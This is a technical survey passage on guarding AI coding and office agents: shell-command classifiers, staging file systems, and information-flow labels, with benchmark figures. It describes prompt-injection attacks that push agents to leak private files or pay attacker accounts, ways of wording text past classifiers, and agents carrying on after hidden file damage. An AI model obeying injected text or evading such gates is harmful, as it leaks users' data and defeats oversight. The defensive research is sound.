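| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

Agent-C's scores are perfect because it is designed never to let a forbidden call through. The completion rates are more informative, because they show that blocking these calls didn't stop the agents from finishing their work. Both models are from 2025, but in October 2026 *Concordat* reported that ordinary agents using two different models still broke the airline's rule about confirming changes with the customer. *Concordat*'s own agent never broke the rule and completed a comparable share of tasks.

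## Classifying shell commands

The compile-time checks in TACIT and ETAS don't cover what a shell command does, because the compiler receives the command as text. Coding agents do much of their work through the shell, so a gate that rated every command as critical would interrupt them constantly. The gate therefore has to distinguish between commands, but the text alone doesn't determine what a command will do.

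### What a command's meaning depends on

Suppose the triage agent wants to rebuild the project's documentation and asks to run `make docs`. The build tool `make` looks up the word `docs` in a project file called the Makefile and runs the commands listed there:

```
docs:
	python build_docs.py --out site
```

If the Python script only writes web pages into the folder `site`, the effect of `make docs` on the outside world is `write-local`. If an engineer later adds a line to the Makefile that uploads `site` to the company's public website, the same command also has the effect `send-out`. As with Scala's `sbt`, the agent may also be able to edit the build file.

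Build tools are an extreme case, but most commands depend on something outside their own text:

| What the meaning depends on | Example |
| --- | --- |
| expansion | in `cat *.md`, the shell replaces `*.md` with the names of matching files before it starts `cat` |
| the environment | `cp report.txt $BACKUP` copies the file to wherever the variable `BACKUP` points |
| current files | `cp draft.md final.md` creates a file, or overwrites one if `final.md` already exists |
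| the program's own arguments | `git status` reads a repository, while `git push` sends its contents to a server |
| scripts that the command starts | `make docs` runs whatever the Makefile lists |

The shell handles the first two and then passes a list of words to the program. Each program interprets those words in its own way.

Commercial coding agents mostly classify commands by their text anyway. OpenAI's *Rules* describes how Codex decides which commands may run outside its sandbox. A rule pairs the first words of a command, such as `git add`, with a decision to allow, prompt or forbid. If a script is a simple chain of plain words joined by operators like `&&`, Codex splits it, checks each command and applies the strictest decision. A rule that allows `git add` therefore doesn't allow `git add . && git push`. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a loop, Codex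 treats the whole script as a single call to the shell without interpreting it.

Claude Code takes more account of what a particular program's options can do. According to Anthropic's documentation, it runs `ls *.ts` without prompting the user, because no option of `ls` can change anything, but it prompts for an unquoted wildcard after `find` or `git`, which have options that can. It also prompts for any command it can't fully parse. But Anthropic warns that a rule matches the text of a command and isn't a security boundary around the program.

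### A resolver with one predicate per class

Taneja and Weber's *resolver*, part of the gate that their company sells, turns command text into one of their 33 consequence classes. Each class *k* has a predicate π_k, a test that is either true or false for a given command *c*. The resolver computes

ρ(*c*) = the most severe class *k* for which π_k(*c*) is true, or `shell_exec` if no predicate is true.

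The command `ls && cat ~/.env` prints a file that usually holds passwords and keys. The predicate for credential access is true, so the resolver classifies the whole command as credential access, regardless of any harmless commands around it. The resolver contains no language model and takes only the command's text as input, so an auditor who runs the same version again gets the same class. Taneja and Weber checked this by classifying 200 commands in two installations with different histories, and all 200 results matched.

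The predicates check where a word is in the command, as well as whether it appears. An early version classified commands as remote code execution because a web address appeared after `npm install`, sometimes hundreds of characters later in unrelated text. The current version requires the address to be where the installer would use it. It still makes a similar mistake when a command writes text to a file, because a dangerous phrase in that text can look like a command.

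The resolver returns only the most severe class, so it loses the combinations that the triage company's table relies on. A gate that uses such a table should keep every match and compute the risk class from all of them.

In an early version, unmatched commands passed through without a class. They now default to `shell_exec`, but this class covers both a command that prints the date and an unfamiliar program that could do anything. `make docs` also gets this class because nothing in its text suggests a more specific one.

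### What a live agent ran

Taneja and Weber tested how well it would work for a company to review the instructions its agent will follow instead of classifying commands one by one. They gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 the documentation of published skills, told it to install each one and confirm that it worked, and recorded the commands it issued. They then ran the resolver on those commands and on every code block in the documentation.

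| Commands the agent ran | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| copied exactly from the documentation | 2 | 1.4% |
| reworded, in a class that the documentation contained | 92 | 63.9% |
| in a class found in no code block of the documentation | 50 | 34.7% |

The agent added checks and options, redirected output and split single steps into several. A reviewer who worked out the possible classes from the documentation would therefore have missed the class of 50 of the 144 commands, all of which fell into the generic shell class. The agent never produced a command in a more severe class than the documentation already contained, so the mismatch was not visibly dangerous. However, the generic class indicates little about a command's effects, so it is hard to tell how much these 50 commands mattered.

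The sample was also narrow. It covered one agent and 39 skills, and the 50 commands were concentrated in 14 of those skills. Taneja and Weber included only skills whose documentation contained at least one class more specific than the generic one. About 1% of publishers' first skills meet that criterion.

In the experiment with 53 skills that produced the gate's 170 decisions, every skill's instructions included an action that the gate never lets run unattended, usually downloading code and immediately running it. The agent attempted such an action for 23 of the skills, and the gate stopped it every time. The resolver also determined which commands counted as attempts, so this result can't show how many dangerous commands it missed. Checking the command itself helped in one case, where the agent tried twice to install a program by following the same line of documentation. The first attempt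 got the generic class and waited for routine review. The second fetched the program through another company's server, and the gate blocked it as remote code execution.

### Scoring a command instead of matching it

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a checker that combines several weaker signals. CARE first rewrites the command into a standard form, without running any of it, and parses the result. It then computes four scores between 0 and 1:

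- *s*_sem for the kind of program and its options
- *s*_path for the files involved
- *s*_pat for matches with 139 known risky patterns
- δ for suspicious structure

The path score depends on the kind of access. Reading a system file with `cat /etc/os-release` scores low, while writing to a system file scores high. The total is

score = 0.3 *s*_sem + 0.3 *s*_path + 0.3 *s*_pat + 0.1 δ

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15, denies one that scores 0.35 or more, and issues a warning for anything in between. For instance, if the only signal is a program score of 0.6, the total is 0.18 and CARE issues a warning. No single signal can bring the total to 0.35, because the maximum score of 1 adds only 0.3. CARE therefore has extra rules that turn some warnings into denials, such as when a command would write to a protected path. It sends the remaining warnings to a language model for a decision.

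Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. It caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 0.9% of the safe ones. A language model used alone on every command caught 67.3% and wrongly blocked 11.3%. CARE used its model for only 23 of the 549 commands, so it took an average of 2.3 milliseconds per command.

Dangerous commands are much rarer in practice than in that test. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would block about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands and miss the other 24. It would also block about 90 harmless commands, so more than half of the commands it blocked would be harmless.

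The language model helped with ordinary commands but not with model-written attacks. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B generate 600 commands from harmful requests and ran them in a sandbox. Without a guard, 74.8% ran successfully. CARE's fixed rules alone, with warnings treated as denials, reduced this to 37.3%. Adding the language model as a judge raised it to 52.5%, because the model approved commands that the rules had flagged. Qwen3-Coder-30B was also the judge, which may explain part of the increase.

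### Effects that several commands produce together

Neither the resolver nor CARE can detect an effect that no single command has. Suppose `make publish` uploads the folder `site` to the public website, and the agent runs these commands as two separate calls:

```
cp notes.md site/
make publish
```

The first command copies a private file from one local folder to another. The second, `make publish`, is part of the company's routine. Together they publish the private file. If the gate classifies `make publish` from its text alone, it must give the same result whether or not the agent has just copied the file, so it must either block every update to the website or let this one through. Better patterns can't help, because the text of `make publish` doesn't show whether the file was copied. Taneja and Weber acknowledge this limit, and Liu and colleagues also leave effects spread over several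 commands out of scope.

The gate needs a record of earlier calls. Rules in the policy language of *Sapien* (2026) describe permitted sequences of calls, as ETAS's trace contracts do, but they can also compare a value in one call with a value from an earlier call. A company could use such a rule to forbid publishing after a private file has entered `site`, but the gate would first have to determine that `cp` put a private file there.

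### Specifications for each program

The gate can work out the effects of a `cp` command from a specification stating that the program reads its source files and writes to its destination. Caruca, by Lamprou and colleagues, can produce many such specifications automatically from test runs. The effect set of a longer command is the union of the effect sets of its parts, as it is for function calls.

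`make` runs the commands in the Makefile, so its effects can't be determined from a specification of `make` alone, and the gate has to read the Makefile too. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a design for agents on supercomputers, with a launch gate that reads shell scripts in a similar way. The gate records which words the shell has yet to expand, opens the scripts that a command starts and follows further scripts to a fixed depth. A sound gate would assign all five effects to anything beyond that depth. For `make docs`, it would also need to analyse `build_docs.py` as Python code and ensure that neither that file nor the Makefile changes between the check and the run.

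### Running the form that the gate checked

Specifications help only if the gate and the shell interpret the command the same way. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) examined eight production coding agents and found that all of them check their own interpretation of a command, then pass the original text to a shell that may interpret it differently.

Li's alternative, ShellPlan, reads the command only once. It accepts a strict subset of the Bash shell language and compiles the command into a *plan*, a structured list of programs, arguments and redirections. It checks each program's arguments against a specification of what that program may do. If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts the listed programs directly through the operating system, without a shell. Li proves that ShellPlan runs only the plan it authorised. Li also proves limits on which programs an approved plan can start and which files it can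 touch, provided that every program in the plan has a correct specification.

ShellPlan accepted none of 4,174 attack commands. Its main drawback is that some legitimate work doesn't fit the subset of commands it allows. Across ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and 93 without it. With ShellPlan, the six strongest models completed 56 of their 60 tasks, including all 36 standard development tasks, while the four weaker models completed 18 of 40. Stronger models seem better at finding another way to write a command that ShellPlan has refused.

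The guarantees don't cover confidentiality, because Li excludes the case where an approved command reads files outside the project. A gate could therefore use ShellPlan to rule out unwanted file changes but not `read-private`. Build tools also remain a problem because no fixed specification can limit what a project's own scripts do.

### Holding changes until someone reviews them

With *staging*, the system doesn't need to predict how a command will change files. The command runs, but the system keeps its changes separate from the real files until someone accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a staging file system built after a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of the reports, a filter judged a command by its text and missed its actual effect. Among the reports that described the agent's reaction,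 68% showed it carrying on as if nothing were wrong.

YoloFS sits between the agent and the ordinary file system. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and shows that version to later commands, so the agent can continue working. After each command, it saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files created, changed and deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit the changes to the real files.

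Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter also deleted documentation, and a build command deleted source files. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. The harmful code was visible in a script in three tasks, behind a Makefile or a longer chain of scripts in five, and inside a compiled program with no source code in three. The agents got no special warning to look for damage.

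| Set-up | Agent undid the damage | Damage held for the user to reject | Agent asked the user | Real files damaged | Command failed to run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Both Claude Code rows used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the difference comes from the file system, not a better model. Codex asked for approval every time because its sandbox had blocked the command, but it showed only the command, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

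In the three tasks where Claude Code accepted the damage, the changes looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder, then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. YoloFS still held these changes back, but no real users took part, so the test doesn't show how often a person would have rejected them.

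Staging could also make an agent undo changes that the user wanted, but it did not lower the success rate in a second test of 112 simple file tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it needed the user's approval 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Each task was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, so the results are weaker evidence about long projects with many changes.

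With staging, a gate can let `make docs` run and then classify the files that actually changed, including changes that several commands made together, instead of predicting what will change. YoloFS commits the same changes that the user reviews, so what happens to the files can't differ from what the user approved.

### What staging can't hold back

Reading a secret changes no files and can't be undone, so YoloFS checks reads while the command runs. The user can set a rule for each path, and if a path is marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the program until the user decides whether to allow the read. The prompt includes the file's name, which gives the user more information than a prompt to approve `make docs` would.

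Network traffic is harder to control. If `make docs` uploads the website, the pages are public before anyone reviews the staged files. *Cordon* (2026) extends staging to outside effects by delaying them until the whole task passes its checks. This could work for the triage agent's comments, which can be posted later, but not for a command that downloads a library, because the command can't continue without the server's reply.

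Once an effect has left the machine, a system can at best *compensate* for it with a second action, such as refunding a payment. *Atomix* (2026) runs such actions automatically when a task fails, but outsiders may already have seen the original effect. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that services should change, for instance by treating an agent's request as tentative until the agent confirms it. A company can't count on this yet, since most services are designed for infrequent and mostly correct requests from people.

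The gate therefore has to control network access before the command runs. Claude Code's sandbox can restrict commands to a list of permitted hosts, and Anthropic notes that every program a command starts inherits the sandbox's limits, so the limits also apply to the scripts that `make docs` runs. But the sandbox checks only the host's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. If the company permits GitHub, the sandbox allows both a command that downloads a public library and one that uploads the private notes. To distinguish them, the gate has to track what data each command sends.

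## Labelling data and checking where it flows

A comment that thanks a user and one that publishes a private README have the same effect set. Under the running set of read effects, both count as possible leaks once the agent has opened a private file. To tell them apart, the gate needs a record of who may read each comment's text and whose text influenced it.

### Labels for readers and trust

Every piece of data gets a label (*t*, *S*), where *t* is its integrity, either trusted or untrusted, and *S* is the set of people who may read it. The simplest systems use only "public" and "secret" for confidentiality, but sets of readers suit emails, chats and shared files better, because each item has its own audience.

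When a program or a model combines two pieces of data, the result gets the *join* of their labels:

(*t*₁, *S*₁) ⊔ (*t*₂, *S*₂) = (*t*₁ ⊔ *t*₂, *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂)

When data from two sources is combined, the result is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both sources may read it. Data may flow from a label ℓ₁ to a label ℓ₂, written ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂, if the move adds no readers and doesn't turn untrusted data into trusted data. These labels form a lattice like the one Denning described, with (trusted, everyone) at the bottom and (untrusted, nobody) at the top.

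Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about adding labels to agents, has an example with two emails. Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet.

| Data | Permitted readers |
| --- | --- |
| Priya's email | {Alex, Priya} |
| Marco's email | {Alex, Marco} |
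| anything the agent writes after reading both | {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex} |

Marco is not in {Alex}, so the gate doesn't let the agent send Marco a reply on its own. The risk here is that a helpful agent might mention a number Marco shouldn't see, even with no attacker involved. If Priya had copied Marco on the email, its readers would be {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could go out.

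The gate also holds back a reply to Priya, which has the same label {Alex}, because it might repeat something from Marco's email. The problem with the reply to Marco doesn't arise if the agent sends it before opening Priya's email.

Information flow control depends on correct initial labels. For an email, a system can take the list of permitted readers from the address lines. GitHub's MCP server can label files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This convention is reasonable, but it mislabels a stranger's bug report as trusted if an engineer pastes it into a file in a private repository.

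### Checking a program before it runs

If an agent submits a whole program, a compiler can check the labels without running it. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) turned Denning's rules into a type system in which every variable has a fixed label. A program may assign an expression to a variable only if the expression's label may flow to the variable's label. This rule catches *explicit flows*, such as copying a private file into a public variable.

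It isn't enough for this program:

```
notes = read_file("notes.md")
if contains(notes, "urgent") then
    status = "yes"
else
    status = "no"
post_comment(42, status)
```

The program copies nothing from `notes`, but anyone who reads the comment learns whether the private file contains the word "urgent". This is an *implicit flow*, because the information passes through the choice of branch. Leaking one bit may not matter much, but a loop can repeat such tests until it has leaked the whole file.

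To catch implicit flows, the checker keeps a *program-counter label*, or *pc*, for the information that determined whether the program would reach the current line. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of the field, give typing rules that amount to the following:

| Code | What the checker requires |
| --- | --- |
| *x* = *e* | label(*e*) ⊔ *pc* ⊑ label(*x*) |
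| if *e* then *c*₁ else *c*₂ | *c*₁ and *c*₂ both pass with *pc* ⊔ label(*e*) in place of *pc* |
| while *e* do *c* | *c* passes with *pc* ⊔ label(*e*) in place of *pc* |

In the example, *pc* starts public. The condition depends on `notes`, so *pc* becomes private inside both branches. The constant `"yes"` is public, but its join with *pc* is private, so the checker rejects the assignment if `status` is public. If the programmer declares `status` private, the checker accepts the assignments but rejects the comment, because posting it counts as an assignment to a public variable.

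After the `if`, *pc* goes back to public, because the program reaches the next line whichever branch it took. A program can therefore examine a private file and then post a fixed thank-you message.

The program-counter label also connects flow control with effect systems. *Giving Semantics to Program-Counter Labels via Secure Effects* (2020) explains that type systems use this label to rule out leaks from code that has effects in a sensitive context. In the company's vocabulary, code that runs only when a private condition holds must not have the effect `send-out`. TACIT's `Classified` wrapper enforces a similar restriction by accepting only pure functions.

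### Noninterference

Volpano and colleagues proved that every program that passes their check satisfies a form of noninterference, the property that Goguen and Meseguer had defined for whole systems. For any label ℓ, if two runs of the program start with the same values in every variable whose label may flow to ℓ, and both runs finish, then those variables also have the same values at the end. The other variables may start with any values in either run.

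If ℓ is public, a triage program that passes the check will post the same comment even if someone replaces `notes.md` with any other file. Earlier proofs compared the analysis with a version of the language that updated labels at run time by the same rules, so a mistake in the rules could have gone unnoticed. Volpano and colleagues instead compared it with the language's ordinary semantics, which has no labels.

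The theorem covers only runs that finish, so a program that loops forever when it finds "urgent" can still leak that fact. It also doesn't cover leaks through timing, and it requires a deterministic language. If the language has a random-number function, two runs can end differently even when no secret has changed, so the theorem no longer holds. That matters for agents because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

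The check also rejects some safe programs. If the example set `status` to `"no"` again just before posting, every run would post the same comment, but the check would still reject the assignments to a public `status` inside the branches.

### Declassification and endorsement

Noninterference is too strict for most useful software. A login page has to reveal whether a password was right, and a reply such as "Thanks, we can reproduce this" depends on private source code. Programs therefore need authorised exceptions. *Declassification* lets more people read a piece of data, and *endorsement* treats untrusted data as trusted.

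Volpano and colleagues considered allowing exceptions through an operator that converts untrusted values to trusted ones. They found that their theorem would no longer hold and that it would be hard to state what the check still guarantees.

One property that can survive is *robust declassification*: an attacker must not be able to affect what a program releases or whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain it with a program much like this one:

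```
if approved then
    summary = declassify(report)
```

An attacker who can set `approved` controls whether the release happens, and one who can get a different secret copied into `report` controls what is released. If attackers can do neither, they learn no more by interfering with the program than by watching it. A reviewer then only has to judge whether the release is acceptable when nobody interferes, instead of considering every possible attack.

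Suppose the company lets its triage agent publish summaries of known bugs from a private file. If the text of an issue can determine which file the agent summarises, a stranger can ask for a summary of any private file.

Endorsement needs its own limit. In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden describe a password checker that endorses each guess before comparing it with the password. The type system lets the checker accept guesses labelled secret, so faulty or malicious code can pass in the stored password and log in without knowing it. Similarly, in a sealed-bid auction, Bob can submit Alice's bid plus one without reading her bid. They prevent both attacks by refusing to endorse data that its supposed author couldn't have read.

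### Tracking labels while the agent runs

A type checker needs a program to check, and the ordinary agent loop doesn't provide one. Many labels are also unknown in advance. For example, the label on Priya's email may depend on whether Marco was copied, which is unknown until the agent fetches it. Most flow control for agents is therefore *dynamic*, attaching labels to values at run time and checking them before each call. Even *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which builds agents in a typed language, relies on a library that raises an error at run time when code influenced by an untrusted website writes to a place that requires the user's level of trust.

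Dynamic tracking handles explicit flows well, because the label moves with the value. It can miss implicit ones. Consider a shorter version of the earlier program:

```
status = "no"
if contains(notes, "urgent") then
    status = "yes"
post_comment(42, status)
```

| Does the file contain "urgent"? | Assignment in the branch | Label of `status` | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | runs, with a private *pc* | private | the gate blocks the comment |
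| no | doesn't run | public | the comment "no" appears |

When the word is absent, the tracker has no assignment to relabel, and the public comment reveals the absence. The tracker could keep *pc* private for the rest of the run, but it would then treat everything afterwards as private. This is *label creep*, the gradual spread of restrictive labels until almost every action is blocked. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a static checker can be more precise here because it examines the branch that didn't run.

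In an agent, most of these branches are inside the model, where no checker can examine them. The model's output therefore usually gets the *context label*, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has read. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), a study of flow tracking for agents, includes implicit control flow as a separate family of test cases.

### How FIDES uses labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that tries to keep the context label from creeping up. It works as follows:

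1. The user's request and the system instructions normally start out trusted and public.
2. Each tool returns its result with labels, which can differ from field to field.
3. If a field would make the context label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a *variable* and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees the other fields as usual.
4. The model can pass the variable's name to another tool. FIDES then inserts the contents, together with their label.
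5. Before the tool runs, FIDES checks the label of the decision to call it and the labels of the arguments.

Suppose a user asks an agent to forward three emails to a colleague. The model can do this without reading them, so the decision to make the call is trusted even though its argument is untrusted. If the task requires the emails' contents, the model can send a question to a second, isolated model that has no tools, and the answer goes into another variable. The main model can also open a variable, but the model's context then takes on that variable's label.

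FIDES applies the two rules introduced earlier, "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Trusted action allows a consequential call only if the model selected it in a trusted context; a stricter form also requires trusted arguments. Permitted flow allows data with permitted readers *S* to go to an audience *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*.

Suppose the triage agent writes a comment itself, without using variables. A public issue has the label (untrusted, everyone), `notes.md` has the label (trusted, engineers), and the audience of `post_comment` is everyone.

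| What the model has read besides the request | Label of the comment | Trusted action | Permitted flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | trusted, everyone | passes | passes |
| the issue | untrusted, everyone | fails | passes |
| `notes.md` | trusted, engineers | passes | fails |
| both | untrusted, engineers | fails | fails |

With permitted flow alone, a stranger's issue can make the agent post spam or an insult, but it can't make the agent publish the notes. Permitted flow would give no protection for a tool that deletes files, because deleting sends no data out. With trusted action alone, the stranger can't trigger a call, but the agent may still publish the notes by mistake.

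A company can also combine the rules so that a comment needs to pass only one of them. The gate then blocks only the last row, which is the lethal trifecta. This applies robust declassification to agents, so private data may go out only when no untrusted text influenced the decision. Microsoft uses this combination in its example policy for sending chat messages.

The combination relies on releases from a trusted context being intentional, but they aren't always. In the two-email example, if the system trusts emails from colleagues, the agent's context is trusted and the reply to Marco passes. The system would stop the reply only if it treated the emails as untrusted or required permitted flow. The company should require permitted flow for `post_comment`, because nobody there needs the agent to publish private files unattended.

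If both rules apply, only the first row passes. With FIDES's variables, the agent can still fetch the issue, leave its body in a variable and post "Thanks for the report", because the model never reads the body. Posting "We can reproduce this" is harder because the model needs information from the issue and the private code to write it.

Costa and colleagues prove *explicit secrecy*, a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It means that for any fixed sequence of tool calls, changing the private data doesn't change what outsiders see. But private data may affect which calls the agent makes, and outsiders who can see those calls may learn something from them. Preventing this would essentially mean banning every publicly visible call after the agent has read anything private.

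### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o and no checks on labels, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 were possible because the model could open untrusted variables and continue. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against either agent.

That zero depends on labels made with knowledge of the attacks. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injections used it. A company has no list of future attacks to label its data from. The tests show that the enforcement works when the labels are right, and they measure how much it hinders the agent.

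| Model | Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o | ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1 | ordinary, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1 | ordinary, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
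| o1 | FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

When nobody attacked, FIDES with o1 completed an average of 61% of tasks across the four domains, while the ordinary agent completed 44% with the same checks and 84% without them. Hiding data in variables therefore recovers less than half of the drop in task completion that the checks cause.

Some of the loss came from models handling variables badly, and o1, the stronger model, did better than GPT-4o. Much of the rest came from the policy working as intended. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an injection would exploit. Travel is the exception, because many of its tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks.

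The policies could also have been stricter. For 21 of the 27 tools with a policy, including the one that sends money, FIDES checked only whether the decision to call the tool was trusted. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, that policy lets the account number come from untrusted text.

### What changed after FIDES

FIDES doesn't show the model which rules apply, so the model may open a variable unnecessarily and have its next call blocked. Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, built an agent called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. PRUDENTIA gives the model each tool's policy and the current context label, and requires it to justify opening a variable before doing so. With o3-mini and no human help, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

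They also changed what counts as success. Since a person can approve a blocked call, they counted the approvals agents needed on completed tasks. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the whole benchmark and FIDES needed 36.8, though PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Users have fewer calls to approve partly because of endorsement. Suppose an untrusted email contains ten tasks, each requiring a consequential call. If the agent opens the email, the user has to approve ten calls. In PRUDENTIA, the agent can instead ask the user to endorse the email once, which keeps the context trusted. This is riskier, because a user who overlooks a malicious line approves it along with the rest. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent for declassification. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the user should decide call by call whether to release private data, because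 the right choice depends on the situation.

PRUDENTIA blocked every attack in 84 test cases on WASP, a benchmark of injections against agents that use websites, and never asked for approval. But the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading any untrusted text. The triage agent's work is harder because it has to understand the issue.

Other designs extend what labels can express or where they can be used. *APPA* (2026) accepts tools that are not fully labelled, but any call it allows with labels missing would also be allowed with the complete labels. Some systems record where each value came from. *SPA* explains that a rule can then require a particular argument to come from a trusted source, which could stop the agent from taking an account number from an untrusted invoice.

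Asking people for endorsements is slow. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might instead mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no prompt injection in it, though they warn against weakening the guarantees this way. An attacker who writes the document, such as a stranger filing an issue, can word it to get past the classifier and have its label relaxed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests relying on authenticated origin, such as signed documentation or a code change from a verified maintainer, whose signature the attacker can't forge.

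## Tracking information through the language model

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and any token in its input may influence any token it writes. The sound choice is therefore to give the output the context label. In the basic design that Costa and colleagues describe, this label covers the tool descriptions as well as the messages.

### How one page taints a session

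Suppose an engineer asks the triage agent to look up a library's known bugs on a public web page, read the team's notes, run the tests, delete the old build and thank the person who filed issue 42. The gate enforces "trusted action", which allows a consequential call only in a trusted context.

| Step | Call | Context label before the call | Trusted action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `run_command`, to download the page | trusted, everyone | passes |
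| 2 | `read_file("notes.md")` | untrusted, everyone | not required for reading |
| 3 | `run_command("make test")` | untrusted, engineers | fails |
| 4 | `run_command("rm -r build")` | untrusted, engineers | fails |
| 5 | `post_comment(42, "Thanks for the report")` | untrusted, engineers | fails |

The engineer asked for all five steps, and the last three don't need anything from the web page. But the gate has no record of which text the model used, so it blocks all three. The comment also fails "permitted flow", because the model has read the private notes. This problem is called label creep, and in a long session it eventually affects almost every call.

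A company could divide the work among several agents, so that the page taints only one of them. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without a language model. The simulation generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, that share was about five percentage points higher when messages went through a central agent than when agents talked directly whenever one needed another's result. The central agent picks up the label of every message it relays and adds it to the messages it relays later.

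Adding agents reduced the share of tainted calls, as did giving the sensitive calls to only a few of them. But in densely connected layouts, the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal layout left some calls tainted, because an agent that needs a sensitive result has to accept that result's label. *APPA* similarly separates an agent's work into branches, each with its own label.

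### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

In the *dual-model pattern*, one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, from 2025, applies this pattern by having the planning model write its whole plan as code. As *SPA* explains, the planning model translates the user's request into a program and never sees the values that the program later produces. For the triage agent, the program might be:

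```
issue = read_issue(42)
kind  = quarantined("Is this a crash or a question?", issue)
post_comment(42, "Thanks. We have filed this as a " + kind)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, although they are closer to labels than to the capabilities in TACIT. Here the records for `kind` and the comment both include issue 42. Before the interpreter posts the comment, it checks the comment's record against a policy for `post_comment`.

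If the issue contains an instruction to publish `notes.md`, the quarantined model may try to obey it. But the program has no line that reads a private file, and the issue can't add one. The attacker can still influence the value of `kind`, and might use it to post an insult or a malicious link. The company can prevent this by accepting only the answers "crash" and "question".

The same weakness is more serious for payments, where the attacker may supply the account number. CaMeL's policies can block such payments, but someone has to write a correct policy for each tool.

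As the comparison with TACIT showed, an agent using CaMeL could complete most of AgentDojo's office tasks under these restrictions, even with a model from 2025.

### Carrying labels into later requests

An agent with memory can also be attacked across requests. Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch a supplier's invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the agent loads the stored invoice into the planning model's context, the model is exposed to the instruction again. If the agent has lost the label on the account number, the payment looks trustworthy.

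*SPA* extends planning in advance to such agents:

1. For each request, the planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can fetch a stored result, call a tool, ask a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch or loop.
2. A checker carries labels through the plan, including a program-counter label for branches and loops. It rejects the whole plan if any tool call would break a rule.
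3. An interpreter runs the approved plan without changing it.
4. SPA stores the results with their labels. When planning a later request, the model sees a description of each result but not its contents.

The descriptions are safe to show because the planning model wrote them before any untrusted text arrived. If the checker rejects a plan, SPA stops instead of requesting another, so the model can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes.

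The evaluation used a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, on AgentDojo and on a new version that splits each task into two to five requests.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| single requests | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| single requests | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| several requests | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| several requests | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

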